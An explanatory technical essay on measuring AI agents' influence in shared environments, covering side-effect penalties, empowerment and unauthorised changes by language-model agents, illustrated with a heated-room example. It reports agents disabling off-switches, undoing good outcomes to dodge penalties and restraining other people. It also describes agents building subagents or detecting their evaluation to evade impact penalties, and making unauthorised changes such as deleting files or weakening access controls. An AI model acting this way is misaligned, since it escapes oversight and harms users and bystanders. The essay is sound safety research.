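# Measuring an agent's influence on a shared environment, and how influence relates to preferences

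## What it means to influence a shared environment

A shared environment is a world whose next state depends on the actions of more than one agent. Examples include roads, fisheries, markets and office buildings. An agent here is anything that selects actions, including people, firms, thermostats and AI systems. An agent's influence is how the environment's later states depend on that agent's actions. Everyone in a shared environment experiences the same later states, so one agent's influence affects everyone else, whether or not they agreed to it.

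People have wanted to measure influence for different reasons. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, survey work that began with organisms and robots. It looked for a general drive that could guide behaviour when there is no particular task, and settled on keeping one's options open. In AI safety, the aim is more to keep track of power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that without a way to measure power, nobody can recognise an AI system that is amassing it, and that people who lose control through many small transfers will need to track how much they still have.

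Putting several agents in one environment does not by itself make them influence each other. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes two agents, each alone in its own copy of a maze, that both receive the average of their two scores. Their payoffs are always equal, but neither agent can change the other's maze, and neither has a reason to move differently because the other exists.

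### States, actions, policies and utilities

The usual formal setting is the Markov game, or multi-agent Markov decision process, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with a set of states, a list of agents, a set of actions for each agent, a number of time steps and a probability distribution over starting states. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and these form the joint action *a*. A transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) then gives the probability that the environment moves from state *s* to state *s′*. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier ones.

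A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each state, possibly at random. Agent *i*'s policy π_i gives the probability π_i(a_i | s) that the agent takes action *a_i* in state *s*. Together, the agents' policies and the transition function determine the probability of every possible course of events.

To represent what agents want, the model must also include a utility function for each agent, which assigns a number to each outcome. When outcomes arrive over time, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later ones less weight, and the agent's total utility is u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + ⋯. A more patient agent has a γ closer to 1. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 in every period forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

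The model's transition function and utility functions can vary independently. Influence depends on transitions and policies, but whether it is good for anybody also depends on utilities.

### A heated room

An AI system, A, controls the heating in a room on behalf of one tenant, U. A can set the valve to 16, 18, 20 or 22 degrees. A second tenant, B, shares the room and can open a window, which lowers the temperature by 2 degrees but never below 16. B is a bystander, meaning that A affects B but does not act for B.

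| Valve setting | Temperature, window closed | Temperature, window open |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 18 | 18 | 16 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 22 | 22 | 20 |

In the baseline, the course of events used for comparison with the actual one, the valve is left at 18 and the window is closed. Other baselines are possible, and the choice among them matters a good deal to any measure of what an agent has changed.

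B comes in two versions. One likes 18 degrees best, with a utility of 1 at 18, 0.5 at 16 and 20, and 0 at 22. The other likes 22 best, and the table is the same for both.

In a variant of the room, A's controller cancels the effect of whatever B does with the window and holds the temperature at 22. B can still open the window, but doing so no longer changes the temperature.

The ordinary room also has a milder case of this, in its first row. Opening the window does nothing when the valve is at 16, but lowers the room to 20 when the valve is at 22. B's influence therefore depends on what A is doing at the time, and is not a fixed property of B or of the window.

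### Changing one action and keeping the rest

Suppose a year of records shows that the valve tends to be high when the window is shut. A may be responding to the window, or B to the valve. But cold weather could also lead A to turn up the heat and B to keep the window closed, without either action affecting the other. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reject shared information as a test of interaction because two agents may share information by drawing on a common source.

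Causal models deal with the problem by describing what would happen if someone changed one variable from outside the system. In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random noise term. An intervention, written do(X := x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Triantafyllou and colleagues define the total causal effect of an action, relative to a reference action, as the probability of an outcome under an intervention that sets the action, minus its probability under one that sets the reference action. An agent has causal influence on an outcome if some change to the agent's action changes that probability. In the room, with the window shut, setting the valve to 22 instead of 18 makes the room 4 degrees warmer, whatever the weather.

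Here, "all else held fixed" means that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, including the one that describes B's behaviour. B's actions can still change in response. If B opens the window whenever the room reaches 22, then setting the valve to 22 leads B to open the window, and the room ends up at 20. The total effect relative to 18 is now 2 degrees. It would be 4 if B's action were also held fixed, so that the window stayed closed. Both numbers are correct, but the first includes B's response and the second excludes it.

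Triantafyllou and colleagues show why the difference matters with a medical case. An AI system suggests a treatment for a patient with sepsis, a clinician may override it, and the patient does badly. A different suggestion might have led to a better outcome even if the treatment itself was no better, because the clinician might have overridden it. Using the total effect to judge the AI system's advice would then credit the advice with the clinician's judgement. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), a follow-up, splits an action's total effect into a part that runs through other agents' later actions and a part that runs through the environment's own transitions.

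Treating other agents as part of the environment is often convenient, and *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) points out that this is possible when their policies are fixed. For example, if B opens the window on half of all days regardless of the heat, A can treat the room as one where setting the valve to 22 produces 22 or 20 degrees with equal probability. The resulting measure of A's influence is valid, but only given B's policy. If a tenant who never touches the window replaced B, the measure would change even though A had not changed.

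### Bits and distances

A causal effect on a single outcome is a difference between two probabilities. Most measures of influence use tools from information theory and probability to compare whole distributions over later states.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random quantity, in bits. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) builds it up from the information in a single outcome. An outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so ruling out half of the probability yields one bit. Entropy is the average of this over all outcomes. If the room is equally likely to be at 16, 18, 20 or 22 degrees, the entropy is 4 × ¼ × log₂4 = 2 bits. If the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, it falls to 1.75 bits, because the temperature is easier to guess.

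Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a room has four equally likely temperatures, and a lamp is lit at the two that are 20 degrees or more. Seeing whether the lamp is lit leaves two possible temperatures, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is zero when the two quantities are independent, and it detects any statistical dependence, while ordinary correlation detects only linear dependence.

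Mutual information is also symmetric. The lamp carries exactly as much information about the temperature as the temperature does about the lamp, though only one of them causes the other. Mutual information therefore measures influence only when there is an intervention. If someone chooses the valve setting independently of the weather and everything else that could affect the room, any information the later temperature carries about the setting must come from the setting's effects.

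Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Oberman (2026) uses this standard definition in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. If the room is at 18 degrees on 70% of days one winter and at 20 degrees on the rest, and the next winter it is at each temperature on half the days, the distance between the two winters' distributions is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

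Neither mutual information nor total variation depends on how far apart outcomes are. The total variation distance between a room always at 18 degrees and one always at 20 is 1, and it is still 1 if the second room is always at 22, because the temperatures serve only as labels. This makes both measures usable in any environment, but they can give a trivial change and a catastrophic one the same value.

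If an agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, its expected utilities under two distributions cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between them. The tenant who likes 18 best expects a utility of 0.85 in the first winter above and 0.75 in the second. This loss of 0.1 is within the limit of 0.2. So a small shift in the distribution can do only a small amount of harm, at least in one period.

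The guarantee weakens quickly over many periods. Oberman uses a bound for two processes that start in the same state and whose one-step distributions (over the action taken and the next state) never differ by more than κ. Their total discounted values then differ by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 100, which is also the largest total an agent with these utilities could have, since 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore does not rule out the agent losing all of this value from a shift of one percentage point per step.

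### What an agent does and what it could do

An agent's exercised influence is the difference its actual behaviour made compared with a baseline, while its capacity for influence is the difference it could make, whether or not it does. Suppose A leaves the valve at 18 all winter. A has changed nothing relative to the baseline, so it has exercised no influence. But A had the capacity for influence, because it could have set the valve to 22 at any moment, and B could then have brought the room down only to 20.

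Researchers measure both exercised influence and the capacity for influence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) measures exercised influence by comparing how often an AI agent approves a proposal in runs where another agent is instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce it and in baseline runs without those instructions. Empowerment, the information-theoretic measure that Salge and colleagues survey, captures capacity. They stress that it reflects an agent's ability to change its future, not whether the agent is doing so. It is also defined without reference to any goal.

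When capacity for influence and exercised influence are both measured in bits, exercised influence cannot exceed capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this. It holds because capacity is a maximum over every way the agent could behave, including the way it does behave. Capacity sets no minimum on exercised influence, however. An agent can leave a very large capacity unused for years, which makes capacity hard to infer from behaviour. Estimating exercised influence requires knowing what would have happened in the baseline, while estimating capacity requires knowing what would happen under all the behaviours the agent has never tried.

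One argument from political philosophy suggests that influence can matter even when nobody uses it. Oberman defines a person's power by what they can still guarantee whatever an AI adviser tells them, and connects this to Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. On Pettit's account, being exposed to another's arbitrary will makes a person less free, even if that will is never exercised. For example, if the tenant likes 18 degrees best and A has left the room at 18 all winter, the tenant has the ideal temperature, but A could change it at any time.

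Neither an agent's exercised influence nor its capacity determines whether anyone welcomes the change. Suppose A moves the valve from 18 to 22 while the window stays shut, making the room 4 degrees warmer. One version of B drops from a utility of 1 to 0, and the other gets its favourite temperature. Any measure based only on temperatures must give the same figure for both. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, similarly separates potential from actual disempowerment. A doctor mediates patients' access to treatment and their understanding of their own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it becomes actual depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest.

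An agent can also get what it wants without having any influence. In the variant where the controller holds the room at 22 degrees, the tenant who likes 22 best could not be better off, but has no say in the temperature. Extra influence can fail to help an agent get what it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct interfaces that give a person control over any number of details, none of which bears on any goal the person might have. Similarly, if B gets a dial that changes the colour of the lamp, B has more influence than before but is no closer to getting the room to 18 degrees.

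This leaves three questions. The first is how to measure influence, given that a measure needs a baseline or a range of possible actions, and may or may not take goals into account. The second is what an observer can infer about agency from influence. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, count influence as one of several dimensions of agency, and even a thermostat has some. The third is when one agent's influence endangers the others who share its environment.

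## How much an agent has changed

Measuring exercised influence takes two choices, a baseline and a distance from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated these choices and showed that each can go wrong in its own way. They were working on side effects, the changes an AI system makes that its task did not call for. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. Nobody can list every object such a robot should leave alone, so researchers tried charging the agent for change in general. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues used, the agent receives at each step

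r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them and β is a weight. The weight lets necessary changes through. An omelette requires broken eggs, and if the omelette is worth enough, the agent pays the penalty and breaks them. Walking around the vase costs only a little time, so the agent walks around it.

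Most of the measures below began as penalties of this kind. This makes them easier to judge, because an agent penalized for a badly measured quantity will behave badly in ways people can observe. However, a large distance does not by itself show whether the agent did well or badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses its baselines as a reference for impact, not for how well the agent performs.

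### What to compare with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the environment as it was when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third, stepwise inaction, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its most recent action.

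The baselines differ over three days in the heated room. The valve starts at 18 with the window shut. On day 1, A turns the valve to 22. On day 2, B opens the window for fresh air, as B would have done anyway, and A does nothing. On day 3, A turns the valve back to 18 while the window is still open. The table gives each baseline temperature, with its difference from the actual temperature in brackets.

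| Day | Actual | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 18 (4) | 18 (4) | 18 (4) |
| 2 | 20 | 18 (2) | 16 (4) | 20 (0) |
| 3 | 16 | 18 (2) | 16 (0) | 20 (4) |

By day 3, A has undone everything it did. The starting-state baseline still gives a difference of 2 degrees, all of it caused by B. The inaction baseline gives 0, which correctly measures what A has changed by then. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes A for turning the heating up and again, by the same amount, for turning it back down, so A is penalized as much for correcting a mistake as for making it.

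Krakovna and colleagues built small grid environments to expose such faults. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Since eating is irreversible, the starting-state baseline penalised the agent when the person ate, and under two of the three distances tested the agent removed the sushi. With either inaction baseline, it left the sushi alone.

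The inaction baseline looks best in the table, but it fails when the agent has done some good. In a second environment, a vase on a belt will fall and break unless the agent takes it off, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Agents trained with most versions of this penalty took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing it.

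Stepwise inaction needs its own fix for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks several steps later, and by then it breaks in the baseline too. The usual fix is to use rollouts, which run both branches forward with the agent doing nothing in either, and to compare the later states as well.

Both inaction baselines also depend on what counts as doing nothing. For A it could mean leaving the valve alone or cutting off the heat, and the two give different numbers. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so compared with that baseline it gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

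### Comparing whole worlds

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) is about a much more powerful system, one that could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a goal like making paperclips or filtering spam. The system's utility is U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is a weight. The utility u is bounded so that success at the task can never make up for unlimited impact.

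Their baseline is a world in which nobody succeeds in switching the AI on. To give that world some probability, they imagine the starting signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it does not. This baseline is still slightly imperfect, because people whose AI failed to start would probably try again.

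At the level of particles, everything anyone does changes the whole future. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe a world w by a vector V_w of chosen variables, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same vector count as the same world. One version of the penalty is then

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

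Measuring an agent's influence by changes in probabilities gives little weight to flukes. If an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then happens to swing a close election, the effect is enormous, but the probabilities barely change because nobody could have predicted it.

If temperature is the only variable in the room, then without A the room is always at 18 degrees. If A keeps it at 22 degrees, the probability of 18 degrees falls from 1 to 0, and R = 1. If A heats it to 22 degrees on three days in ten, R = 0.3.

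Taking the maximum over single cells can miss a large change, and this problem grows with the number of variables. Suppose the future without the AI is spread evenly over a thousand vectors, and the future with it is spread evenly over a thousand different ones. No vector's probability has changed by more than 0.001, yet the two distributions don't overlap at all, so their total variation distance is 1. The formula does detect an AI that restricts the future to a few outcomes, which is roughly what Armstrong and Levinstein expected of a powerful AI without restraints. They also allow for softer versions of the maximum.

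A second test of theirs is how much it matters to know that the AI was switched on. Take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and a large set ℱ of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

with the maximum taken over every u′ in 𝒰 and every collection S of facts from ℱ. If the AI has low impact, then learning X should hardly alter anyone's expectations, whatever else they know. This is the one measure in this section that can register B's discomfort. If 𝒰 contains the utility function of the tenant who likes 18 best, A's heating lowers its expected value from 1 to 0, and R = 1. However, the tenant who likes 22 best goes from 0 to 1, and R is again 1, because the formula takes the absolute value. It also works only if 𝒰 covers more or less everything people care about, which is uncomfortably close to the list that the low-impact approach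 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another proposed measure of an AI's impact is detectability. At a later date, say after fifty years, someone examines a growing random sample of the remaining evidence until the odds that the AI was switched on, or that it wasn't, exceed ten to one. The smaller the sample needed, the greater the impact.

All of these penalties require choosing a value for μ. The obvious method is to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this is safe. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and become dangerous at the next, with no useful range in between. Any action could also have a large impact by these measures, because people might report and discuss the fact that the AI had acted, and the discussion might affect policy or later research. One way to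 avoid this problem is to exempt a single output, such as a message with investment advice, and penalise everything else, but the message is then as dangerous as before.

Several low-impact systems can also have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein use this in a thought experiment about aiming a laser at an asteroid. One AI computes the horizontal coordinate and another computes the vertical one, and each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI's impact is low, but it hits when both are on. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with the harmful case, in which several robots jointly produce a side effect and receive one joint penalty. Its method splits the penalty by estimating, for each robot, what would have happened if that robot had behaved differently.

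### What is still within reach

Counting which variables differ gives an open door and a burnt one much the same score. Reachability measures separate them by how easily the agent could get back. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ_r = 1, this is just the highest probability of ever getting there.

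The obvious distance is then unreachability, 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline state. The trouble is that it takes its maximum value of 1 for anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, the average loss over all states:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

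Suppose the valve in the room has a ratchet, so that A can turn it up but never down. The window is shut, and the states are the four temperatures. From 18 degrees, A can reach 18, 20 and 22. Moving to 20 puts 18 out of reach, and moving to 22 puts both 18 and 20 out of reach. Unreachability is 1 for both moves, while relative reachability is ¼ for the first and ½ for the second.

Without the ratchet, A can turn the valve from 18 to 22 and back again, so every temperature is still available after A turns it up. With γ_r = 1, the relative reachability penalty is zero. With γ_r = 0.9, it is 0.025, because getting to 18 now takes one step instead of none, a loss of 0.1 on one of the four states. The penalty depends on whether A could restore the old temperature, even if A has no intention of doing so. It doesn't reflect that the tenant who likes 18 best may spend the whole winter at 22, or that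 B, who can only control the window, can no longer get the room below 20.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, possibly with weights learned from human feedback. That would help with the ratchet but not here, since 18 degrees remains within A's reach whatever its weight. They also consider penalising a loss of empowerment, but point out that this would miss more, because an agent that replaced the sushi with a vase could have as much control as before.

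### What other goals would still be worth

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R_1, R_2 and so on, which the agent is not trying to maximise. For each of them, Q_{R_i}(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

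PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_{R_i}(s, a) − Q_{R_i}(s, ∅)|

and give the agent the reward R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s). SCALE is normally the sum of the values Q_{R_i}(s, ∅), which stops the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering.

Designers often specify the wrong goal at first, and correcting it later is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal needed. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, but the auxiliary goals can be random because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Smashing a factory's expensive machine hurts nearly every goal that involves making things, including the one its owners will eventually specify. Relative reachability is the special case with one auxiliary goal per state, in which only losses of ability count.

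Suppose the room has four auxiliary goals, one for each temperature, and each is worth 1 for every period the room spends at its temperature. The window is shut and γ = 0.9. If A leaves the valve at 18, the 18-degree goal is worth 10 and the other three are worth 9 each, since A would need a period to move the valve. If A turns it to 22, the 22-degree goal rises to 10 and the 18-degree goal falls to 9. The penalty is the total change, 2, and the scale is the total value if A leaves the valve alone, 37, so the ratio is about 0.05. With the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used by default, A turns up the heat whenever U's gain is worth more than about 0.04. This threshold is the same for both versions of B.

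The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent can achieve nothing after it is shut down, so avoiding shutdown increases its ability to achieve almost every goal. If only losses counted, the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues accept this but note that penalising gains also gets in the way of desirable change.

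### The tests

Turner and colleagues compared variants of AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The side effects were wedging a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, letting a vase break after rescuing it, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions. The full version of AUP used stepwise inaction, absolute differences and rollouts computed with a perfect model of the environment.

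| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, learned without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
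| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures match the theory's predictions. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure goals or states. In the crate environment, five random goals were enough, which supports the idea that abilities rise and fall together, at least in a world that small.

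Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three distances, averaging 20 runs of each. In an environment with a box, unreachability failed under every baseline because pushing the box anywhere already incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well under all three baselines. For each penalty in each environment, the researchers kept the β that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. Their results therefore show that a good β existed, but a designer without that measure might not have found it.

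Relative reachability in its exact form compares all pairs of states, which is impractical outside small gridworlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, and concluded that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states. It used a single auxiliary goal, the output of a small network that had learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, and trained the agent on four tasks. The side-effect score was the distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and the green cells as they would have been had the world evolved without the agent.

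On the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39% of its side effects. On the other three tasks, AUP caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of that agent's side effects, and on one of them it also earned less reward. A simpler penalty on change from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but earned less reward. When cells appeared on their own, the starting-state baseline caused the same problem as in much smaller worlds, and the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

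These are good results for such a crude auxiliary goal, but the researchers tested the agents in the worlds they had trained in, which is an easier test than new worlds. The researchers were surprised that adding more auxiliary goals did not improve the results as it had in the gridworlds. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Clinginess

None of these tests contained another agent with choices to make. The person in the sushi restaurant eats whatever arrives, and SafeLife has no people in it. In a shared environment, a penalty on change can make an agent what researchers call "clingy", meaning it has a reason to stop everyone else from changing things too.

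Day 3 in the heated room shows how this happens. The window is open, and under the starting-state baseline A is penalized for any temperature other than 18. Its best move is to set the valve to 20, which brings the room to exactly 18 while the window is open. When B shuts the window, A turns the valve back down. A cancels the effect of whatever B does with the window, like the controller that holds the room at 22. A takes away B's influence without being asked to, because doing so keeps the penalty low.

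The inaction baseline fixes part of this, since it includes whatever B would have done anyway, but not what B does in response to A. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a shelf to a table, and someone who would never have noticed it on the shelf picks it up and breaks it. The vase would be whole if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalized for someone else's decision. It could avoid the penalty by leaving the vase on the shelf, but also by keeping people away from the table. The better an agent is at predicting such responses, the more of them it has a reason to prevent. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world where the AI never started has the same problem on the largest possible scale.

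Turner and his colleagues address this with the stepwise baseline, which they chose partly to allow for the responses of people in the environment. By the time the person reaches for the vase, it is on the table in both branches, so the robot is not penalized for what happens next. But the rollouts that catch delayed effects bring the problem back. If the robot's model predicts, when it moves the vase, that someone will break it two steps later, the breakage appears in only one branch and the robot is penalized. With short rollouts or none, the robot is not penalized for slow damage of any kind.

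Turner also developed a stricter measure. At each step, it compares what follows if the agent acts with what follows if it stops, and penalizes the agent only for effects that depend on its acting and that actually occur in the end. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it gets no penalty. When other people choose to cause an effect, the measure attributes it to them. This solves clinginess but assumes that the agent cannot manipulate anyone. An agent that wants a vase broken can threaten or persuade a person into breaking it, and the measure will attribute the damage to that person.

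I do not think a cleverer formula gets out of this, and Turner was pessimistic too.

An agent can light a forest fire itself or make a remark that leads someone, through a long chain of events, to light one, and there are many cases in between. Deciding which of these to attribute to the agent requires a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable, which a measure of distance between states does not provide.

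### The subagent loophole

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself could still do, so an agent that can build another agent may be able to avoid the penalty. Suppose it builds a subagent to pursue the assigned task without restraint. It also tells the subagent that if the first agent ever pursues an auxiliary goal, the subagent must help it do exactly as well as it could have if it had never built the subagent. Every Q_{R_i}(s, build) then equals Q_{R_i}(s, ∅), and the penalty is zero. From the next step onwards, the stepwise baseline includes the subagent, so the subagent's actions occur in both branches.

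A could install a second controller in the room that provides any temperature A asks for. When A doesn't ask for one, the controller holds the room at 22 and keeps the window bolted. A's abilities don't change, and A incurs no penalty for the bolt.

No gridworld agent can do this, so the tests could not have revealed the problem. Comparing whole worlds, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, solves it, because a world with an unrestrained subagent looks very different from one where the AI never started. But that comparison also penalises the AI for everything people do in response to it, which brings back clinginess. Turner later suggested dropping the auxiliary goals and penalising changes in the agent's ability to achieve its own assigned goal, which a subagent working on that goal should increase. He acknowledged that an agent might instead build a device to detect when it is following its do-nothing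 policy.

### Measuring change in current AI agents

Work on these penalties continues on a small scale. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages the losses over several value functions. The agent ignores gains, like the variant of AUP that failed the off-switch test. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures give clear guidance but suit only simple environments, because they require fully observable states.

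Researchers who study AI agents built on language models have mostly used a different baseline, which is what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the set A of changes the request permitted. A program then extracted the set W of changes the model made and reported W \ A, the changes the model made that the request did not permit. If a user asks to cancel one meeting and the model cancels the whole series, the series cancellation is in W \ A.

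Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% and had little relation to how often the models completed the task. More than half of the violations came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies the same outcome, which it calls "harmful success", in coding agents. These agents can finish a harmless task while deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls.

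An authorisation baseline avoids several of the problems above. It needs no model of what would have happened otherwise, and it gives the agent no reason to restrain other people, since their changes never enter W. It measures compliance, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* states explicitly that it does not measure harm. If U tells the agent to set the valve to 22, then W \ A is empty, even though B likes 18 degrees and never authorised anything.

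## How much an agent could change

The distance from the inaction baseline is zero for an agent that has done nothing, however much it could have done, so measuring its capacity for influence requires a different quantity. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance are all useful because they bring more options. Othello players had similarly found that a player with more available moves usually does better. But a count of available actions is a poor measure of control, because different actions may have the same result, and an action's result may vary. Empowerment uses the theory of communication channels to deal with both problems.

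### Actions as messages

A channel turns an input into an output, with a probability for each possible output. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. For empowerment, the inputs are the agent's actions and the output is a later state. Starting from state s, the empowerment of an agent that takes n actions is

E_n(s) = max_{p(a₁,…,a_n)} I(A₁,…,A_n ; S_n | s)

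where the maximum is over all probability distributions p on sequences of n actions, and S_n is the state after the last of them. It may help to imagine someone sending messages with nothing but the valve, to a friend who can see only the thermometer. With the window shut, four settings give four temperatures, so each setting can carry log₂4 = 2 bits. A therefore has 2 bits of empowerment. If every setting led to the same temperature, A would have none.

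This formula uses hypothetical behaviour. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. They then choose the actions at random, so cold weather can't produce a false reading, as it could in the records of the valve and the window.

The distribution that achieves the maximum also doesn't prescribe how the agent should act. Some researchers build agents that seek empowerment by moving towards states where their capacity is high. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that such an agent's rule for choosing actions differs from the distribution that achieves the capacity.

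The original 2005 definition used the agent's own sensor as the output, so it counted only influence that the agent could perceive. Under that definition, a patient who can make a neuron fire but never perceives the result has no control over the neuron, even if a neurosurgeon can see it fire. If A had no thermometer and could see only a lamp that lights up at 20 degrees or more, its empowerment would be 1 bit instead of 2. This definition suits a theory of what motivates an organism, but it suits a shared environment less well because B feels the cold whether or not A can detect it. The figures for the room below all use the actual temperature.

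A's capacity also depends on how finely the states are described. With a continuous dial and a perfect thermometer, it would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor to keep the capacity finite. It also lets the researcher select which parts of the state to count, and a figure in bits means little unless that selection is stated.

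### Options, noise and the horizon

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, splits the information between an action and the next state into two entropies:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term is the variety of states that may follow, and the second is the variety that remains once the action is known. Reliable options increase only the first term, while noise increases the second. If a broken valve produced one of the four temperatures at random, whatever its setting, the temperature would have 2 bits of variety. Knowing the setting would not reduce that variety, so the difference between the terms would be zero.

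In a milder version of the room example, B opens the window at random on half of all days, and A uses each valve setting equally often. The entropy of the temperature is 1.91 bits. Once the setting is known, the remaining uncertainty about the temperature is 0 bits for a setting of 16 and 1 bit for 18, 20 or 22, which averages 0.75 bits. The temperature therefore carries 1.91 − 0.75 = 1.16 bits of information about A's choice.

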